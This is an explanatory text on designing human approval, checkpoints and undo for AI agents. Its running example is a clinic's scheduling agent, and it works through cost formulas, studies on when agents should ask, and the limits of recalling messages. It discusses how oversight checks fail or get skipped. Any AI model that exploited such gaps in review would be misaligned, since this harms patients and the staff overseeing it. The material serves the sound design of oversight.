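AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in software between the agent and its tools, so that they still apply if the agent loses an instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did. The reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or the system should use a safe default. For the clinic, that could be to keep the old appointment and alert the receptionist.

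Under the scheme, each company decides what counts as low, medium or high risk. A clinic might put moving a check-up in the first or second tier, because it can usually undo the change. But if the clinic applied the third tier literally, every email would need approval, including "we have received your request", even though the Commission's draft exempts such acknowledgements in recruitment. AWS gives no figures for how many errors the tiers prevent or how much work they create for reviewers.

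## Working out which actions need a check

Under Amazon's tiers, each company decides which actions are risky enough to need approval. It can do this by comparing the time and effort a check takes with the loss the check is likely to prevent. Researchers were already applying this reasoning to email and calendars in the 1990s.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that worked with the email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was high enough, LookOut looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could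 edit and save.

To set the threshold, Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The scores below are invented.

| What the system does | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Leave asking aside for now. If the user wants an appointment, acting is better than doing nothing by *B* = 0.5. If not, acting is worse by *C* = 1. Let *g* be the probability that the user wants one. Acting is the better choice when its expected gain, *g* × *B*, is greater than its expected loss, (1 − *g*) × *C*. Rearranging gives a threshold:

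*g* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With these scores, the system should act if it is more than 67% sure.

Letting the system ask the user adds a middle range between doing nothing and acting. A question is a small nuisance to someone who wanted the appointment anyway, but it is far less annoying than a calendar that opens for no reason. Comparing the expected scores for all three options shows that the system should do nothing below 33%, ask between 33% and 89%, and act above 89%. If the user were so busy that a question scored only 0.6 and 0.5, asking would never be the best option and the single threshold of 67% would apply again.

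The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower when a large screen makes the calendar less disruptive, or when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the system fails to help. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

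LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, not the probability that it had the right date. An agent can assign a 99% probability to Anna Larsen wanting to move her check-up and still misread 06/04. When LookOut could not find a specific day, it showed the most relevant week or month and let the user choose. Horvitz describes this as "doing less" but doing it correctly. The clinic's agent could similarly offer the free slots in a week instead of booking one.

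LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, because users saw each appointment before they saved it. An agent that sends its own messages needs a higher confidence threshold. If an unwanted message does 19 times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent should be at least 95% sure that a message is wanted before sending it.

The system can also delay a question. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) weighs the harm from delaying an alert against the disruption to the user from showing it. By this reasoning, a receptionist should hear at once about a doubtful appointment for this afternoon, but could review doubtful appointments for next month together at the end of the day.

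*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to modern agents and weighs lost privacy and the burden of undoing wrong actions. It also bars an agent from taking an action when it doesn't know whether it has permission, however large the expected benefit. The agent may ask for permission instead.

### A cost test for approval

A similar comparison can show whether someone should check an action that an agent proposes, such as a letter it has drafted. The test needs these values:

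- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong;
- *d*, the catch rate;
- *c*, the cost of checking one action;
- *a*, the share of correct actions that the checker wrongly rejects;
- *k*, the cost of each wrong rejection;
- *N*, the average loss if a wrong action goes ahead.

A check pays when:

*p* · *d* · *N* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *a* · *k*

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per action, and the right side is the checker's time plus the loss from rejecting good work.

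*N* depends on reversibility. Let *u* be the chance that somebody notices the error in time, *R* the cost of repairing it then, and *L* the full loss if nobody does:

*N* = *u* · *R* + (1 − *u*) · *L*

Suppose the agent gets 2% of actions wrong and a receptionist catches half of its errors. Each check takes her 20 seconds, which costs £0.10 at £18 an hour. She also wrongly rejects 10% of good actions, and each wrong rejection costs £1. The table applies these invented values to an internal calendar hold, which reserves a slot that only staff can see, and to a letter giving a patient an appointment date.

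| | Calendar hold | Appointment letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing in time (*u*) | 90% | 20% |
| Repair cost (*R*) | £2 | £10 |
| Full loss (*L*) | £30 | £500 |
| Average loss per error (*N*) | £4.80 | £402 |
| Loss prevented per check | £0.05 | £4.02 |
| Cost per check | £0.20 | £0.20 |

Checking the hold costs four times as much as it saves. Even a perfect check would save only £0.10, so training the receptionist to check more carefully would not make it worthwhile. Checking the letter saves about 20 times what it costs, even though the agent is no more likely to make a mistake with the letter than with the hold.

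The test compares a check with no check, so a poor check can easily pass. If the receptionist catches only 10% of the errors in letters, the check prevents a loss of £0.80 and still pays for itself, as it does at any catch rate above about 2.5%. But at 10%, the errors she misses cost an average of £7.24 per letter, compared with £4.02 if she catches half.

The clinic should therefore compare different checks too. Raising the catch rate from 10% to 50% is worth £3.22 per letter, which would pay for almost 11 more minutes of the receptionist's time. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took only 7 to 23 seconds longer with the better displays than with a short description. Showing the patient's email next to the letter is probably worth the extra seconds.

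The formula assumes that checkers catch serious errors as often as minor ones. If the receptionist notices spelling mistakes but misses letters to the wrong Anna Larsen, her catch rate will be high but the check will prevent little harm. It is safer to do a separate calculation for each serious type of error.

### The reviewer's own errors and time

Reviewers can also turn a right value into a wrong one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for single fields that allows for this. Let *q* be the probability that the software's value is right and *r* the probability that the value is still wrong after review. Review has the lower expected loss when:

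*q* < 1 − *r* − *c* / *L*

Suppose a review costs £0.10 and leaves 0.5% of values wrong. If an error would cost £5, a person should review any value with less than a 97.5% chance of being right. If an error would cost £500, the threshold is about 99.5%. A single threshold for every field would therefore either waste time on low-stakes fields, such as preferred appointment times, or leave too many errors in high-stakes ones, such as allergies. If the software is wrong less often than the reviewer, review makes the record worse, however much an error would cost.

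The rule works only if the confidence scores are accurate for whole fields. The paper warns that a score that is accurate for single words or parts of words may not be accurate for a document.

The cost of a check also depends on what else the reviewer has to do. A twenty-second check may cost £0.10 in wages, but much more if a patient is waiting at the desk. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this delay to the cost of review, so the busier the reviewer, the riskier a draft must be to be worth checking.

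Several agents may also need the same person at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that can look for missing information themselves, ask a person, or work on other parts of the job. They show that an agent's uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should ask. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can do that work while it waits. If it finds the answer itself, it can withdraw the question.

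In simulations, a method that accounted for how tasks delay one another had an average cost 18–31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask a person. The simulated person always answered correctly, so the reduction would be smaller if a hurried receptionist gave wrong answers.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can be worth using even if a person must check everything it does, provided checking is much faster than doing the work, as when software extracts values from documents. The tool is not worth using when checking takes nearly as long as making the decision.

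### When to check during a long job

Suppose a doctor is ill and the clinic's agent has to move 12 appointments. It must find the patients, choose new slots, update the calendar and write to everyone. If it starts with the wrong week, every later step will be wrong too. The receptionist could check each step, which is tedious, or check only the final result and risk having to start again.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the checkpoints that minimize total time. They first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks each. People typically checked whether the result was right, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

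Their model assigns each step a probability of being right and assumes that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong. It works backwards from the end of the job. For each step the user might have verified last, it calculates the expected time for every possible next checkpoint and picks the one with the shortest.

Early checks can save time. Suppose the agent makes an error at step 2 of a ten-step job. If the user checks only at the end, the agent carries out ten steps and then redoes nine, making 19 in all. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent carries out five steps, redoes four and then does the last five, making 14. If the error is at step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the extra check only adds time.

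More reliable agents need fewer checkpoints. In a simulated 16-step job, the model placed a checkpoint at nearly every step when each step had at most a 70% chance of being right. When that chance was 99%, it placed only one, at the end.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's checkpoints cut average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the extra checkpoints.

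The saving would probably be smaller for a more reliable agent, because extra checkpoints only add time to runs without errors. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error. The simulated agent got 87.5–93% of steps right, so it would have completed only about a third of its jobs without an error.

The model also assumes users always judge a checkpoint correctly. But in five of the 40 trials with real agents, people failed to identify an error. In two of these, it was unclear whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. A missed error is a particular problem because the model treats every step before an approved checkpoint as correct. If the receptionist approves the wrong week at step 3 and notices the problem at step 10, she will start her search at step 4.

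In one common error in those trials, the agent's list of actions read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. This would be easy to miss in an office, because someone who checked only the list would approve the wrong date.

The model accounts only for time and lets the agent redo any step, but in practice the agent can't take back a letter that a patient has already read. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. At the clinic, the receptionist should check the new slots before the agent sends the first message, even if the model places the checkpoint later.

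### Undo instead of approval

Approval stops some errors before they take effect, and undo reduces the harm from the rest. If undo works well enough, approval may not be worth the effort, but an undo button alone does not make an action reversible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state. The agent, or the person it works for, must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no one outside can have seen the change or acted on it. A calendar entry that only staff can see may meet all three conditions, but it no longer does once the calendar automatically sends the patient an invitation.

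Restoring an old version can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file and a colleague's later change, then restored the original. This erased the colleague's change every time. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's change if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line. If the clinic restored yesterday's calendar to undo one wrong booking, it could lose every booking that staff had made since.

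The same undo command can work in one program and fail in another. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored the unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in an editor with formatting, the kind many email programs use. The clinic should therefore test an undo command on its own system before relying on it.

An agent also needs to record the old value when it changes a field, or it can't restore that value later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that few can undo the consequences of acting on a bad record, especially outside their own system.

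### Sent messages

Most ways to "unsend" an email work by delaying it. Gmail waits five seconds by default and 30 at most, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. The delay helps someone who spots the wrong name just after clicking "Send", but not a clinic whose agent sends messages overnight.

Recall is an attempt to take back a delivered message. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) states that its business email service can recall messages only within the sender's own organization. A planned extension will cover other organizations that add the sender to a list of permitted senders. Neither version could recall a letter emailed to a patient's personal address, and no recall can undo a disclosure once someone has read the message.

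Holding messages for longer before sending them can be useful if somebody looks at them during that time; otherwise it only makes them late. Suppose the clinic holds each appointment letter for an hour, and this raises the chance of noticing an error in time from 20% to 60%. The average loss per error falls from £402 to £206. With 2% of letters wrong, that saves £3.92 per letter, almost as much as the £4.02 saved by having the receptionist approve each one.

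Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call it "compensable", because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended message to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Which description fits depends on the error. A correction can repair a wrong appointment date if it reaches the patient before she books a day off work, but it can't repair the disclosure of her test results to a stranger.

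Many developers follow a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends approval for every irreversible action, including every email. This rule is easy to enforce but, like Amazon's third tier, it covers even routine acknowledgements. Suppose 0.5% of acknowledgements are wrong and each error costs £1. A check that catches half the errors would save an average of a quarter of a penny per message. Approving thousands of these messages could also make the receptionist less careful with the important ones.

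Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in the job, when the agent is less likely to discover afterwards that it misunderstood. The clinic's agent could prepare all 12 new appointments and draft all 12 letters before sending any. The receptionist could then check the whole plan in one batch.

### Errors that nobody notices

Some errors are easy to undo but likely to go unnoticed. Suppose the agent enters "no allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. Correcting the field takes seconds, but the error may surface only when a doctor prescribes the drug.

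If an error costs £1 to repair when someone notices it in time and £5,000 otherwise, and the chance of noticing in time is 5%, the average loss per error is about £4,750. Even if the agent gets only one such field in 1,000 wrong, a check that catches half of the errors saves an average of about £2.38 per field. A rule based only on whether the field can be changed back would let the agent act without that check.

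The chance of noticing an error depends partly on who sees the result and how often. A patient may question an appointment letter if the date falls on a day she always works. Staff look at a calendar hold every day, but an allergy field may go unread for years.

### What if nobody knows the error rate?

An organization rarely knows how often its agent gets a particular action wrong, but it can calculate the error rate at which a check becomes worthwhile. With the values used above, that rate is 8% for the calendar hold and 0.1% for the appointment letter. The clinic then only needs to know whether its agent's error rate is likely to be above or below those thresholds. The best model in WorkBench caused harmful side effects in 1.9% of tasks, so it would be rash to assume a rate below 0.1% for letters without testing.

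Showing that an agent is reliable enough takes many checks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical rule: for 95% confidence that an error rate is below a chosen level, the number of cases checked without finding an error must be about three divided by that level. The clinic would need 36 correct cases for the hold and about 3,000 for the letter. It should repeat the count after a model update, because the new version may behave differently.

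Until then, it is safer to assume that the agent is worse than it looks. Lijo models checking as a search in which longer checks find more errors, but each extra minute finds fewer. In his example, a person takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Overestimating the AI's accuracy tenfold can waste 33.5 minutes per task, mostly later, through missed errors, while underestimating it tenfold wastes about seven minutes.

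He also tested how false confidence affects an AI reviewer, which checked financial briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment had no human reviewers, but the result fits the concern that a good sales pitch can make people check too little.

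A better agent may not reduce errors for patients. In Lijo's model, people check less as the agent improves, so the share of finished tasks that contain an error stays the same until the agent is accurate enough to need no check. Until then, the improvement only saves time. The exact result depends on how quickly people find errors, but an organization that cuts checks after every upgrade could easily see the same effect.

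### Losses to other people

The person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the consequences of a mistake. If Anna Larsen receives the wrong appointment date, the clinic may lose £20 on an empty slot, while she loses a day's pay and waits another month for treatment.

If the clinic counts only its own £20, the average loss per wrong letter falls from £402 to £18. A check then prevents a loss of £0.18 and costs £0.20, so the clinic would drop it. The full loss in the formula must therefore include losses to patients and anyone else affected, because otherwise the test would only measure whether a check saves the clinic money.

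Some losses also can't sensibly be priced. A clinic should not risk sending one patient's test results to another just because the expected cost of the mistake is lower than the wages of a receptionist to check. It is better to treat confidentiality as a fixed limit, as *Proactive Service Agents* treats permission, and to use the cost test only for choices within that limit.

An average error rate can also hide which people the errors affect, so the clinic should estimate the rate separately for names that proved difficult in its tests.

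### Many small errors

Suppose the clinic's agent makes 10,000 calendar holds a year and gets 2% wrong. The 200 errors would cost £960 in total. Approving every hold would cost £1,980 and prevent only half of that loss. More holds would increase both the cost of approval and the loss it prevents, so higher volume alone doesn't make approval worthwhile.

It does make a cheap programmed check more attractive. Suppose a rule costs a tenth of a penny per hold, catches 30% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of good holds. Over the year, it would prevent losses of £288 and cost £108. A clinic could use the money saved on approvals to improve the rule.

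Reviewers can also have more to check than time allows, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that they must then skip some items or check each one less thoroughly. It cites patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents after promotions that give them less time per application. The patents they grant are also less valid on average.

A receptionist with two hours a day for 20-second checks can check 360 actions. If 2% are wrong and she catches half of those, she misses 3.6 errors a day. If the agent's workload doubles to 720 actions and she still checks only 360, about 10.8 errors get through, three times as many as before.

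Small errors may also have a common cause. If an update makes the agent put a tenth of 200 daily holds on the wrong day, a random sample of 20 has a nearly 90% chance of including one. Checking the sample would correct few holds, but the clinic could then fix the fault the same day. The formula doesn't count this benefit because it treats each action separately.

### Matching actions to checks

The organization, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends tying high-impact actions to particular tools instead of letting the model judge impact from the wording of a request. The software can then require approval whenever the agent uses one of those tools, such as the one that sends test results.

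The table applies this approach to the clinic. Its entries are judgements based on the types of error above and their consequences, because nobody has tested the whole scheme.

| Action | Who or what checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Internal calendar hold | Software checks the date, weekday and clashes; a person reviews a sample | Before saving; sample each week |
| Acknowledgement of a request | Software confirms that the reply goes to the original sender and contains only standard text | Before sending |
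| Moving an appointment at a patient's request | Patient confirms the full date and time; software or the receptionist confirms her identity | Before the change; software then rereads the saved entry |
| Letter with an appointment date | Receptionist, with the patient's request and the calendar entry on the same screen | Before sending |
| Test results or other confidential details | Member of staff who can compare the recipient with the patient's record | Before sending, every time |
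| Allergy or medicine in a patient's record | Second person enters the value from the original without seeing the agent's version | Before doctors can rely on it |
| Deleting emails or records | Software moves them to a holding folder; a person approves the permanent deletion | Before the holding period ends |
| Several linked changes, such as moving a day's appointments | Receptionist checks the whole plan | Before the first message goes out |
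| Requests the agent has not acted on | Receptionist compares incoming requests with completed work | At least once a day |
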